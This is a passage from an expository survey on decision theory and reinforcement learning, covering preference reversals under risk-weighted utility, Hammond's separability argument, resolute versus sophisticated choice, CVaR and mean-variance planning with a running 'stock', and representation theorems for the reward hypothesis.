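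The rule is ordinary expected utility when r(p) = p. With r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because squaring shrinks the weight of any improvement that is less than certain.

Beforehand, the plan to take the sure option guarantees 1, so it is worth 1. The plan to gamble gives a 99% chance of at least 1 and a 10% chance of 2, so it is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. The agent therefore plans to take the sure option. If it reaches the choice, however, the gamble is worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, while the sure option is still worth 1, so the agent now prefers to gamble.

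The function r is the same throughout. At the start, the agent could be certain of getting at least 1. Giving up that certainty lowers the value by 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, while a 10% chance of a further unit adds only 0.01. At the choice, the chance of getting 2 is 10/11, which squaring reduces by a much smaller proportion. An expected utility maximiser would prefer the gamble both times, by 1.09 to 1 at the start and by 1.82 to 1 at the choice.

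The two plans mix the sure option and the gamble, respectively, with an 89% chance of 1. This mixing reverses the agent's preference, which violates independence. If the other branch paid 0 instead of 1, the agent would plan to gamble, valuing the gamble at 0.02 and the sure option at 0.0121. In Allais's example, many people likewise take the safe option when the part common to both gambles is a good prize, and the risky option when it is nothing.

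### Hammond's argument from decision trees

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond argued that an agent that chooses sensibly in decision trees must satisfy independence. Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, restates the argument with three premises:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The agent has some way of behaving in every finite decision tree, whatever its arrangement of choices, chance events and final consequences.
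- *Separability.* The agent does the same thing at a choice whether the tree starts there or started earlier. (Hammond's name for this is dynamic consistency.)
- *Reduction.* Only the available lotteries over final consequences matter. If two trees offer the same lotteries, the agent ends up with the same ones in both. (Hammond calls this consequentialist choice, but other writers use "consequentialism" for separability.)

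To derive independence, suppose an agent takes A when offered a choice between lotteries A and B. Now put that choice after a chance event, so that the agent reaches it with probability p and otherwise receives C. By separability the agent still takes A, so it ends up with a mixture of A and C. In another tree, the agent chooses once, before any chance event, between the mixture of A and C and the mixture of B and C. Both trees offer the same two lotteries, so by reduction the agent must take the mixture of A and C here too, as independence requires.

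A similar construction rules out cycles. Suppose the agent takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. When all three are available, it can't take A, because in a tree where it first either takes B or moves on to a choice between A and C, it never ends up with A. Matching trees exclude B and C, which leaves nothing to take and contradicts the assumption of an unrestricted domain. Hammond concludes that the agent's behaviour reveals a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. If its behaviour also changes continuously with the probabilities, the agent maximises expected utility.

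The chance events in these trees must have positive probabilities. If the agent had zero probability of reaching a choice, every action there would lead to the same overall lottery, and the premises would imply that the agent is indifferent between all consequences.

Buchak's agent can't satisfy both separability and reduction. It gambles when offered the choice on its own, but would pick the sure option if it had to choose a whole plan at the start. If it gambles when it reaches the choice, it ends up with a lottery it would have rejected in a single choice, which violates reduction. If it takes the sure option, it acts differently from how it would if the tree had started there, which violates separability.

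Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, bases the argument on regret. He takes the idea from the statistician Leonard Savage, who had given Allais-type answers himself and came to regard them as a mistake. Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio, for a total of $2,228.41. The difference seems trifling until the man reflects that he would not spend $93.85 on a radio if he already owned the car. Hammond requires that in every decision tree an agent avoid consequences it could have predicted it would regret. He proves that an agent can do this only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a counterpart of independence for events with unknown probabilities.

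This version still relies on separability. For each event, Hammond assumes a relation that determines which of two consequences is regrettable and does not vary with the risks the agent ran earlier. Suppose an agent takes the sure option in the Allais tree because it was certain of at least 1 from the start and did not want to give that up. It could deny that it has anything to regret. Hammond's condition counts its choice as a mistake only because the gamble is better when considered alone.

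### Rejecting separability

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects separability. In his view, an agent that has borne a risk has consumed it, and this can affect what it wants next, as eating a meal can. At the choice in the Allais tree, the agent should therefore still compare whole plans, 1 against 0.9901, and take the sure option. Like the discounter whose weights are fixed to dates, it keeps to its plan because its preference has not changed.

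A case about fairness makes this view attractive. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson discuss Peter Diamond's example of someone who must give an indivisible good to either Robbie or Bobbie. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one herself, because the toss gives each a chance. If the coin favours Robbie, a sensible person gives him the good, because Bobbie has had his chance. If she instead ignored the toss because it was in the past, she would be back in her original position and would want to toss again.

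Bradley and Stefánsson explain her preference by supposing that chances have value in themselves and that this value diminishes at the margin, so that half a chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good. On this account she may reasonably violate both separability and reduction, because she cares about who had a chance of what, and the final allocation leaves that out.

It is less clear that the same defence covers money or utility. An agent that follows Machina's advice takes the sure option if the other branch would have paid 1 and the gamble if it would have paid 0, even though that branch can no longer happen and nobody was treated unfairly in it. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether the agent can still value the security it had at the start once the uncertainty has resolved.

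The philosopher Edward McClennen also rejected separability in a 1990 book, but he started from the plan. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) explains that McClennen viewed resolute choice as cooperation between an agent's present and future selves. Jaffray's main worry is whether the later selves would cooperate, since game theory predicts that each would do what is best from its own position. He also points out that without separability, Bellman's principle fails, so an agent can't find its best plan by working backwards through the tree. Comparing every plan at the start soon becomes impractical.

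Jaffray therefore looks for weaker forms of cooperation that are easier to compute. In one, each self promises only to choose actions that belong to at least one undominated plan. (A plan is dominated if another available plan never does worse and sometimes does better.) This protects the agent from money pumps and from paying to avoid information, but Jaffray constructs a case in which the agent still ends up with a dominated plan. A stronger procedure prevents this. It first generates a set of undominated plans by maximising expected gain under various probabilities, which does allow backward reasoning. Each self then chooses only among the continuations that keep the whole plan undominated.

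### Sophisticated choice and its costs

According to Bradley and Stefánsson, most decision theorists think rationality requires sophisticated choice. A sophisticated chooser satisfies separability. It foresees that it will gamble at the Allais choice, so at the start it values its prospects at 0.9901.

A sophisticated chooser may then give up some utility to restrict its own options. Suppose someone offers it a guaranteed utility of 0.995 before the chance event, in exchange for leaving the tree. It accepts, because it expects only 0.9901 from staying. But staying and taking the sure option would have given it 1 whatever happened, so it has chosen a dominated plan. A naive chooser would turn the offer down, expecting to get 1, and would then gamble if it reached the choice.

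The sophisticated agent may also give up utility to avoid information. It would choose the sure option if it had to decide before learning which branch had occurred, but it would choose the gamble if it learned the branch first. It would therefore give up as much as 0.0099 in utility to decide without knowing the branch.

Jaffray constructs a similar case about ambiguity, where an agent does not know the probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent gives a bet on red a weight of 1/3, but it distrusts unknown odds, so it gives a bet on black and a bet on yellow a lower weight, say 1/5 each. Another bet is on black if a fair coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. This bet has a probability of exactly 1/3 of winning, whatever the proportions, so the agent gives it a weight of 1/3.

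Suppose the agent can either commit to the combined bet for a prize of 100, with a guaranteed bonus of 1, or wait for the toss and then choose between a bet on red with no bonus and a bet on the colour assigned to the side that came up, with a bonus of 2. Waiting and betting on the assigned colour would leave it 1 better off than committing, whatever happened. But after the toss, the agent values that bet at only 2 + 20 = 22 and the bet on red at about 33.3. It foresees that it would bet on red, and since committing is worth about 34.3, it commits, even though waiting and betting on the assigned colour dominates that plan.

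*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* uses losses of this kind to argue that rational preferences satisfy independence. The argument compares the prospects of following whole plans, and a defender of sophisticated choice can question that comparison. In the Allais tree, the agent passes up 1 because it knows that it would not take it later. Nothing outside the agent prevents it from following the better plan, but it can't get the plan's benefits just by adopting it at the start. If a choice is rational whenever it is best given the agent's true beliefs about its own future choices, then none of the agent's steps is a mistake.

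An agent can avoid reversals by giving up reduction, so that its preferences depend on how a lottery unfolds. It works out the value of each later choice and treats that value as a final outcome. In the Allais tree, Buchak's formula then gives the plan to gamble a value of 1 + 0.11² × 0.65, or about 1.008. This is more than 1, so the agent plans to gamble and does so. But it values the same lottery over final outcomes at 1.008 if it comes in two stages and at 0.9901 if it comes in one.

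### Buchak's defence and the replies

Buchak defends preferences like these by appeal to the structure of a gamble as a whole. Under expected utility theory, an agent decides how much it values each outcome and how likely it considers each one, but must combine these by averaging. She argues that agents also have to decide how much the chance of something better should make up for the risk of something worse, and that reasonable people may decide this differently. Two people who agree about every outcome and probability may still differ in how much they care about the worst case. Independence rules out this kind of concern, so an argument for independence that assumes each branch should be valued in isolation gives people who have the concern no reason to change their minds.

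She also accepts that an agent of this kind will sometimes refuse free information, and argues that this can be reasonable because evidence can mislead. In the Allais tree, an agent that learns its branch before choosing will gamble if it gets the chance, which gives it a 1% overall chance of ending up with 0. A cautious agent could have guaranteed itself 1 by deciding in advance.

The philosopher R. A. Briggs replied that these preferences lead agents to choose dominated plans, as in the case of the guaranteed 0.995. This is a stronger objection than an appeal to independence, since even very cautious people prefer more to less in every circumstance. Buchak's agent can avoid the loss by being resolute. The objection therefore depends on whether a rational agent may be resolute, and on whether a plan the agent will not carry out counts as an option.

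Another reply, from the philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg, is that an agent that cares about the whole structure of its prospects has to count all the risks it faces, not just those in the current choice. Suppose that the rest of the agent's life independently adds a utility between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², the plan to gamble is then about 0.08 better than the plan to take the sure option, whereas it was 0.01 worse without the background risk. The agent plans to gamble, and it still wants to when it reaches the choice. Background risk thus makes the rule less prone to reversals in this case, but it also makes the rule worse at explaining the preferences that Allais described.

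### Risk objectives in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers face the same problem when they want an agent to avoid bad outcomes as well as achieve a high average return. One common objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean return in the worst cases, such as the worst 60%. Another, the mean-variance objective, subtracts a multiple of the variance of the return from its mean.

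Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 on heads. On tails it chooses between a sure 1 and an even gamble on 3 or 0. There is no discounting. The options have the following values before the toss and at the choice:

| Objective | Before: sure 1 | Before: gamble | At the choice: sure 1 | At the choice: gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.5 | 5.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| CVaR, worst 60% | 2.5 | 2.92 | 1 | 0.5 |
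| Mean minus variance | −14.75 | −13.44 | 1 | −0.75 |

Under CVaR, the agent plans before the toss to gamble if it lands tails, but after tails it prefers the sure 1. Under the plan to gamble, the worst 60% of cases before the toss are a 25% chance of 0, a 25% chance of 3 and 10 percentage points of the 50% chance of 10. Their mean is (0 + 0.75 + 1)/0.6, or about 2.92. Both outcomes of the gamble fall entirely within this 60%, so the agent compares their average, 1.5, with the sure 1. After tails, the worst 60% of the gamble includes the full 50% chance of 0 but only 10 percentage points of the 50% chance of 3, so the chance of winning counts for much less.

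The mean-variance agent reverses its plan for a different reason. The total variance is the average variance within the two branches plus the variance between their means. If the agent gambles after tails, the variance within that branch rises, but the branch's mean moves closer to 10, and the total variance falls from 20.25 to 19.19. When the agent makes the choice after tails, the difference between the branch means no longer counts towards the variance, so the gamble increases it.

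Both agents become more cautious when they reach the choice, whereas Buchak's agent becomes bolder. So a designer can't assume that an agent trained to be cautious about its whole return will depart from its plan only by choosing safer options.

### Keeping a running total

If the designer wants the agent to carry out the plan that is best by the initial objective, how can it compute that plan one step at a time? For CVaR, a method that Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced in 2011 starts from the following identity, where G is the total return and q is a target:

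CVaR = max over q of ( q + E[min(G − q, 0)]/0.6 ).

The expression min(G − q, 0) measures how far the return G falls short of the target q. For any fixed q, maximising the average of this expression is an expected utility problem. The agent can solve that problem backwards for every possible q and then choose the best q.

In the coin example, the best target is 10. After tails, the agent has collected nothing, so it is 10 short. Taking the sure 1 would leave it 9 short, and gambling would leave it 8.5 short on average, so it gambles as planned. With a target below 2, it would take the sure 1 instead.

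The agent must know how far it is from the target when it acts. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds this number to the state and calls it the stock. The stock starts at some value c₀, here −10, and after each reward r it changes from c to (c + r)/γ. Dividing by γ keeps it in the units of the current step. If γ is 0.9 and an agent with a stock of −10 receives a reward of 1, its stock stays at −10, because a reward at the next step counts for only 0.9 as much. At every time t, the sum of the stock and the return still to come equals the sum of the initial stock and the whole return, divided by γᵗ. An agent that improves the first sum therefore improves the second.

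The method also works for goals other than avoiding risk. Pires and colleagues describe an agent that collects apples, each of which increases its stock by 1, and whose goal is to finish with a stock as close to zero as possible. Without retraining, it collects three apples if its stock starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2.

For CVaR, this procedure implements resolute choice. If the agent recomputed CVaR at the choice, the best target would be 1 for the sure option and 3 for the gamble, and it would take the sure option, which has a CVaR of 1 against the gamble's 0.5. The stock instead keeps the target at 10, so the agent takes the gamble even though its remaining return has the lower CVaR. A resolute hyperbolic discounter likewise exercises when it reaches the gym door, even though exercising is the worse option by its preferences at that moment. The target also depends on a branch that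 did not happen, since it is 10 only because heads would have paid 10.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, call such policies time-consistent, meaning that they stay optimal under the initial objective, and describe the approach as precommitment. The mathematics shows how to carry out the initial plan, but not why the agent should still care about the initial objective after the toss. The philosophical debate about resolute choice addresses that question.

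The same method works for the mean-variance objective if a quadratic utility centred on a fixed reference point replaces the shortfall. In the coin example, the reference point is 5.75, the mean of the best plan. Moghimi and colleagues use a version of the quadratic that levels off at its peak, so a higher return never has lower utility. This version agrees with mean minus variance only if no possible return is too far above the mean.

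Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² is a weighted average of CVaRs at every level, so it needs a utility function rather than a single target. For the Allais tree, the best such function assigns −1 to an outcome of 0 and 1 to outcomes of 1 and 2. With this function, the agent values the sure option at 1 and the gamble at 9/11, and it keeps to its plan. Within a single decision problem, a resolute agent of this kind therefore acts like an expected utility maximiser whose utility function was fitted to that problem at the start.

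### When step-by-step planning works

Pires and colleagues identify two properties that an objective must have for planning with a stock to work. One is indifference to mixtures. If one set of prospects is at least as good as another in every state the agent might be in, it must also be at least as good when chance decides the state. This property is close to independence, and CVaR lacks it. In the coin example, under CVaR, the sure option is better after tails and the options are equal after heads, yet the gamble is better overall. The method works because fixing the target first replaces CVaR with an expected utility, which has the property.

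The other property is indifference to the discount factor: multiplying all returns by γ must not reverse a preference. The mean-variance objective lacks this property. At the choice after tails, its value is 1 for the sure option and −0.75 for the gamble. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, the values would be 0.1 for the sure option and 0.1275 for the gamble, because the variance would be a hundredth as large. Pires and colleagues prove that if an objective lacks either property, then in some problem an agent that knows the optimal return distributions and always takes the action that looks best can still follow a suboptimal policy.

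Moghimi and colleagues avoid the second requirement by letting the policy depend on the date as well as the stock. They define the stock with a general discount function d(t) instead of γᵗ, so the method handles both hyperbolic discounting and attitudes to risk. The agent plans backwards from a known final step, and at each step it converts the stock and the remaining return into the units of the first step before evaluating them. They prove that the resulting policy is optimal under the initial objective if that objective is indifferent to mixtures. For CVaR and similar measures, the agent then searches a grid of initial stocks. With exact planning and a grid spacing of 0.1, their bound on the loss from using a grid is about 0.13 for CVaR over the worst 60% of returns.

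In a problem without a final step, suppose an agent's only objective is a total return above zero. At each step it can take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait. Waiting one more step doesn't lower its utility, because a discounted reward is still above zero. An agent that breaks this tie in favour of waiting may therefore wait forever and get nothing, like the agent with a two-step horizon, although here no preference ever reverses. The failure occurs because the utility function jumps at zero. Pires and colleagues prove that their method works in discounted problems if, in addition to the two properties, a small change in the distribution of returns always causes at most a proportionally small change in the objective.

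### Objectives that need no running total

Some objectives can be optimised without adding a stock to the state. Pires and colleagues report a result by Marthe and colleagues (2024) for undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps. In these problems, planning on the original states alone can optimise an objective that depends on the distribution of returns only if that objective is the expected value of a linear or an exponential function of the return.

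Exponential utility has this advantage because past rewards factor out. If the utility of a total x is −exp(−λx), where λ measures aversion to risk, then for an agent that has already collected c, the utility of a further x is exp(−λc) times −exp(−λx). The first factor is the same for every option, so c never affects the agent's choice. Under discounting, the agent's aversion to risk about returns measured at step t is effectively λγᵗ, so it needs to know t but not its running total.

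Other utility functions do require a running total, but they need not make preferences inconsistent. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total return, and it has the same choice between a sure 1 and an even gamble on 3 or 0. With nothing collected, it prefers the sure option, by an expected utility of 1 to 0.87. With 10 already collected, it prefers the gamble, by 3.38 to 3.32. Because the agent counts what it has collected, the total return is the final consequence, so the agent satisfies Hammond's premises and never has to act against its present preference. It would sometimes reverse its plans if it applied the square root only to future rewards.

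The effect of discounting can also depend on an agent's attitude to risk. Moghimi and colleagues compute the best initial plan for an agent that moves through a grid towards one of six goals. A nearby goal pays 70 or 0 with equal probability, for example, and the farthest pays 40 or 30. They compare a risk-neutral agent with two risk-averse agents that have exponential utility, under exponential and hyperbolic discounting, and all six combinations lead to different goals. Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer goal but makes both risk-averse agents choose a farther one. Hyperbolic weights fall steeply at first and slowly later, which favours the nearest gamble for the risk-neutral agent and a safe, distant payoff for the risk-averse agents.

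A designer who wants to avoid both a running total and reversals can change the objective. Moghimi and colleagues contrast the CVaR of the whole return with *dynamic* risk measures, which the agent applies at each step to the values of the next step. In the coin example, gambling after tails has a value of 0.5, so before the toss the plan to gamble is worth (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10)/0.6, or about 2.08, while the plan to take the sure 1 is worth 2.5. The agent plans to take the sure 1 and does so. Like the agent that treated the value of its Allais choice as a final outcome, it has given up reduction. It also no longer maximises the mean of the worst 60% of returns. Moghimi and colleagues set such measures aside because they are hard to interpret.

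## Representation theorems on what a reward signal can express

Discounting and attitudes to risk concern how an agent weighs the rewards it is given. A more basic question is whether a designer can write every goal as a reward. In his *reward hypothesis*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

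Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is just a prescribed action for every state, the hypothesis is trivially true. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a reward of +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other makes the prescribed policy optimal. But whoever writes this reward must already know what to do in every state, and the reward treats every mistake as equally bad. The theorems in this section start from a richer idea of a goal, in which the agent or its designer can compare any two things that might happen.

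### The Markov Reward Theorem

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) treats a goal as a ranking of histories and of lotteries over histories. A history is a finite sequence of transitions, each an observation followed by an action. One policy is better than another if, from some number of steps onwards, the agent always prefers the lottery over histories that the first policy produces. This definition covers both tasks that end and tasks that continue forever. The ranking of histories and lotteries does not depend on the environment, which only limits the histories that can occur.

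The first four of their axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy them exactly when they maximise the expected value of some utility function:

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who can't rank justice against mercy, but doesn't consider them equally good either, violates this axiom.
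- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who prefers the sea to the mountains, the mountains to the city and the city to the sea violates it.
- *Independence.* Mixing both lotteries with a third does not change the preference between them. The Allais choices in the previous section violate this axiom.
- *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who prefers two dollars to one, but would not accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second dollar, violates it.

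These four axioms are enough for a weak version of the reward hypothesis. They give every history a utility, and we can define the reward for a transition as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. However, this reward may depend on everything that has happened, so computing it may take unlimited memory. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference, to get a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest transition.

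Write t·A for the transition t followed by the lottery A. The fifth axiom gives each transition a number γ(t) between 0 and 1. It requires that the agent prefer t·A to t·B by exactly γ(t) times as much as it prefers A to B. Since a ranking contains no amounts, Bowling and colleagues express the requirement with lotteries. If γ(t) is 1/2, for instance, the agent must be indifferent between these two:

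- a 2/3 chance of t·A and a 1/3 chance of B
- a 2/3 chance of t·B and a 1/3 chance of A

Putting t first halves the importance of whether A or B follows, and doubling the probability makes up for it.

The Markov Reward Theorem states that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if it maximises expected utility for a utility function of the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where h is any history, r(t) is a Markov reward, and the empty history has utility 0. The proof that the axioms imply this form is short. The first four axioms supply u, and r(t) is defined as the utility of the history that contains only t. Applying the fifth axiom to h and the empty history shows that u(t·h) exceeds r(t) by γ(t) times u(h), which is the formula.

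This is the Bellman recursion with a discount factor that may vary between transitions. If γ(t) is 1 throughout, the agent maximises total or average reward. A constant value below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a value of 0 marks the end of an episode.

The gym example shows that hyperbolic discounting, which Bowling and colleagues do not analyse, conflicts with their fifth axiom. Suppose the agent ranks every history by its hyperbolic return. On their own, exercising is worth −1 and going home is worth 0. When the purchase comes first, the two histories are worth 1 and −1. Adding the purchase changes the difference from −1 to 2, so γ for the purchase would have to be −2, but the axiom doesn't allow negative values. The agent satisfies the other four axioms.

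### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

In a 2021 paper, David Abel and colleagues considered goals that a designer could specify as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of histories of a fixed length. They found goals of all three kinds that no Markov reward can express in a given environment.

In one type of counterexample, whether an action is desirable depends on what the agent does elsewhere. Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a green button. The designer wants it to press a different colour in each room, so the acceptable policies are red then green and green then red. If a reward makes both policies optimal, the two buttons must tie for the highest Q-value in each room. Pressing red in both rooms is then optimal too, so no Markov reward makes only the two acceptable policies optimal. Bowling and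 colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom, because the better button in the second room depends on what the agent did in the first.

Memory solves this problem. If the state includes the last button pressed, a reward of 1 for changing colour is enough. Bowling and colleagues report that in 2022 Abel and others published a general procedure for adding states of this kind.

The other type of counterexample involves behaviour that never occurs. Suppose the designer accepts only the policy of pressing green in the first room and red in the second, but pressing green in the first room keeps the agent there forever. A policy of pressing green in both rooms produces the same history, so it earns the same return. This goal conflicts with the earlier assumption that preferences between policies depend only on the histories they produce, but it violates none of the five axioms.

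Constraints cause a different kind of failure, which the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári raised against the reward hypothesis in 2020. Suppose an animal gathers as much food as it can while keeping its expected danger at 1 or below, and it ranks anything over the limit below anything within it. It has three options:

| Option | Food | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Near patch | 1 | 1 |
| Far patch | 4 | 2 |
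| Stay home | 0 | 0 |

The animal prefers the near patch to the far one, which is over the danger limit. Now suppose a coin toss sends it home on tails and lets it go to a patch on heads. A plan to visit the far patch on heads has expected food of 2 and expected danger of 1, which is within the limit. A plan to visit the near patch has expected food of only 0.5. The animal now prefers the far patch, which violates independence. Its preferences also violate continuity, because it prefers the near patch to staying home and staying home to the far patch, but any mixture of the two patches is over the limit and so worse than staying home.

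Before the toss, the animal plans to visit the far patch, but if it applies the limit again after heads, it prefers the near one. Bowling and colleagues discuss a principle they call sequential consistency, which forbids this kind of reversal. Under this principle, if one continuation of a history is better than another once the history is certain, it must also be better while the history is only one possibility. Independence implies sequential consistency, which they consider much harder to reject than independence.

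Without the coin toss, the animal does best by choosing at random, with equal probability, between going to the far patch and staying home. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so no reward can make randomising strictly better.

Giving the agent memory can also let a reward produce the best policy without matching the objective's whole ranking of lotteries. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. Suppose its objective is the mean of its total minus three times the variance. It should always choose the opposite of what it received, which guarantees a total of 1. They attribute this case to a violation of the fifth axiom and suggest adding the first reward to the state. A reward for finishing with a total of exactly 1 then produces the right behaviour. But the objective also violates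 independence, so no reward can match its ranking of every lottery, however much the agent remembers.

### A ladder of axioms

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, which allow any utility for each trajectory (their term for a history). They then consider three further axioms, each of which restricts the form of utility more than the one before.

| Further axiom | Utility of a trajectory |
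|---|---|
| None | Any number |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t) × utility of the rest, with m(t) positive |
| Additivity | r(t) + utility of the rest |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

*Memorylessness* requires that what happened before a state not affect how the agent ranks the lotteries that start there. The agent therefore ranks continuations from the next state the same way whether or not a transition t comes before them. Two expected utility scales for the same ranking can differ only in their zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Adding t changes the zero point by the reward r(t) and the unit by the multiplier m(t).

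Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth axiom if γ(t) may exceed 1. (They state the result for every γ(t) of 0 or more, but 0 has to be excluded, because it makes the agent indifferent between continuations that it would otherwise rank.)

*Additivity* fixes the multiplier at 1. Suppose a diner chooses a spicy first course worth 3 or a mild one worth 2, then a good second course worth 10 or a plain one worth 5. The spicy dish dulls the palate, so the second course counts for only a tenth as much after it. The diner prefers the good second course after either first course, as memorylessness requires. Yet spicy followed by good is worth 3 + 1 = 4, while mild followed by plain is worth 2 + 5 = 7, so the meal with the higher-valued dish at each course is worth less overall. Additivity rules this out and lets an agent optimise each part of a trajectory separately.

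An additive agent can still discount. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh treat discounting as a chance that the process stops, multiplying the probability that it continues by γ at each step. This is the same idea as discounting for the risk of death.

*Path-obliviousness* means that the utility of a trajectory depends only on its first and last states. Chess has this property because a win counts the same however the player achieved it, but figure skating does not, because the judges score the whole performance. The utility is then the difference between the values of a single function φ at those two states. In the spicy and mild example, the two first courses would have to be equally good if they led to the same state.

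### Discount factors that depend on the transition

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had derived the form with a reward and a multiplier in a slightly different way. He ranks *prospects*, each consisting of a state and a policy to follow from it, rather than histories, because a history leaves out the risks the agent ran. For example, to judge a walk that passed close to danger, we have to decide whether to consider only what happened or also what could have happened.

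Pitis has seven axioms. Four are equivalent to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Another makes the agent indifferent between policies that produce the same process, and another requires that events in the very distant future matter less and less. The remaining axiom, dynamic consistency, requires that the agent's preferences between plans for tomorrow be the same today as they will be tomorrow. He derives the equation

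U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a)·E[ U(s′, Π) ],

where Π is any policy and the discount factor Γ may differ for each state and action.

An example with a cliff shows why a fixed discount factor is not enough. An agent walks forever along one of three paths on the side of a cliff. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Suppose its best option is to jump down without delay, which is worth 80 from the middle path and 70 from the high path, and that delaying the jump by one step lowers either value by 10.

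With γ = 0.9, postponing the jump forever lowers a path's value by 10 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 100. Staying on the middle path is then worth −20 and staying on the high path −30, when the values should be 0 and 50. This ranks the two paths in the wrong order, and no other fixed γ corrects the ranking, because the reduction is the same on both paths. With a discount factor of 0.875 for a step along the middle path and 0.5 for a step along the high path, the reductions are 80 and 20, which gives the right values.

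Strotz's theorem does not apply to the cliff example, because the weight of a future reward depends on the agent's route to it as well as on the delay. The agent is still consistent, because taking a step does not change how the agent ranks the possible continuations of that step.

Pitis even allows Γ to exceed 1 for some transitions, so what follows counts for more than it would on its own. Earlier economists had ruled this out by assuming that every sequence of actions has a utility within fixed limits, including one that repeats the same action forever. Pitis replies that many sequences can never occur, just as a chess player can't make the same pawn move every turn, so an agent need not have preferences about them. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) reports a similar result in economics. John Stachurski and Junnan Zhang showed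 that Bellman's principle holds when the discount factor varies with the state, as long as it is less than 1 on average in the long run.

Pitis constructs a reward that makes the same policy optimal, and gives it the right value in every state, for any fixed γ below 1 and any preferences that satisfy his axioms and have an optimal policy. In the cliff example with γ = 0.9, this reward is −2 for each step along the middle path and −3 for each step along the high path. An agent that learns the optimal policy will correctly jump down at once. But an agent that learns imperfectly may have to choose between suboptimal policies, and the constructed reward ranks staying on the middle path above staying on the high one.

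### Combining objectives with different discount rates

A fixed discount factor also causes problems when an agent serves several objectives. Suppose one person discounts by 0.9ᵗ and another by 0.5ᵗ, and they agree to average the two weights. The average weight is 1 for an immediate reward and 0.7 for a reward one step later, so a reward of 1 now is worth more than a reward of 1.3 one step later, which is worth 0.91. At delays of ten and eleven steps, the average weights are about 0.175 and 0.157. The earlier reward is then worth about 0.175 and the later one about 0.204, so the preference reverses.

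Neither person ever changes their mind. The patient one always prefers to wait, since 1.3 × 0.9 is more than 1, and the impatient one never does, since 1.3 × 0.5 is less than 1. When the rewards are only a short time away, the impatient person's stronger preference decides the outcome. When the rewards are ten steps away, the impatient person gives both almost no weight, so the patient person's preference decides the outcome.

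Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes a similar conflict within one agent, which can work or play each day. Playing earns 0.5 from an objective that discounts by 0.5 per day, and working earns 0.3 from an objective that discounts by 0.9. The agent adds the two values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
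| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again and ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table. This agent is a naive chooser with exponential objectives.

Pitis shows that adding the values follows from plausible assumptions. One is *Pareto indifference*, which means that if two options are equally good under every objective, they are equally good under the combined preference. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the preferences for each objective and the combined preference all satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, Pareto indifference makes the combined value a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant.

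Pitis then proves that no method of combining objectives can satisfy both these axioms and dynamic consistency if it must work for every set of objectives and give each one some influence. If two plans for tomorrow are equally good for the play objective but not for the work objective, the combined preference between them depends only on work. When the agent takes some action today before following either plan, the difference in value between the plans is multiplied by 0.9 for the work objective, so the combined discount factor for that action must also be 0.9. But by the same argument, two plans that differ only for the play objective require that factor to be 0.5, which is a contradiction.

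The result requires the discount rates to differ, since objectives with equal rates can be combined without difficulty. It also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Pitis considers whether there is a single correct rate of time preference to impose on all the objectives, which would remove the contradiction, but leaves the question open.

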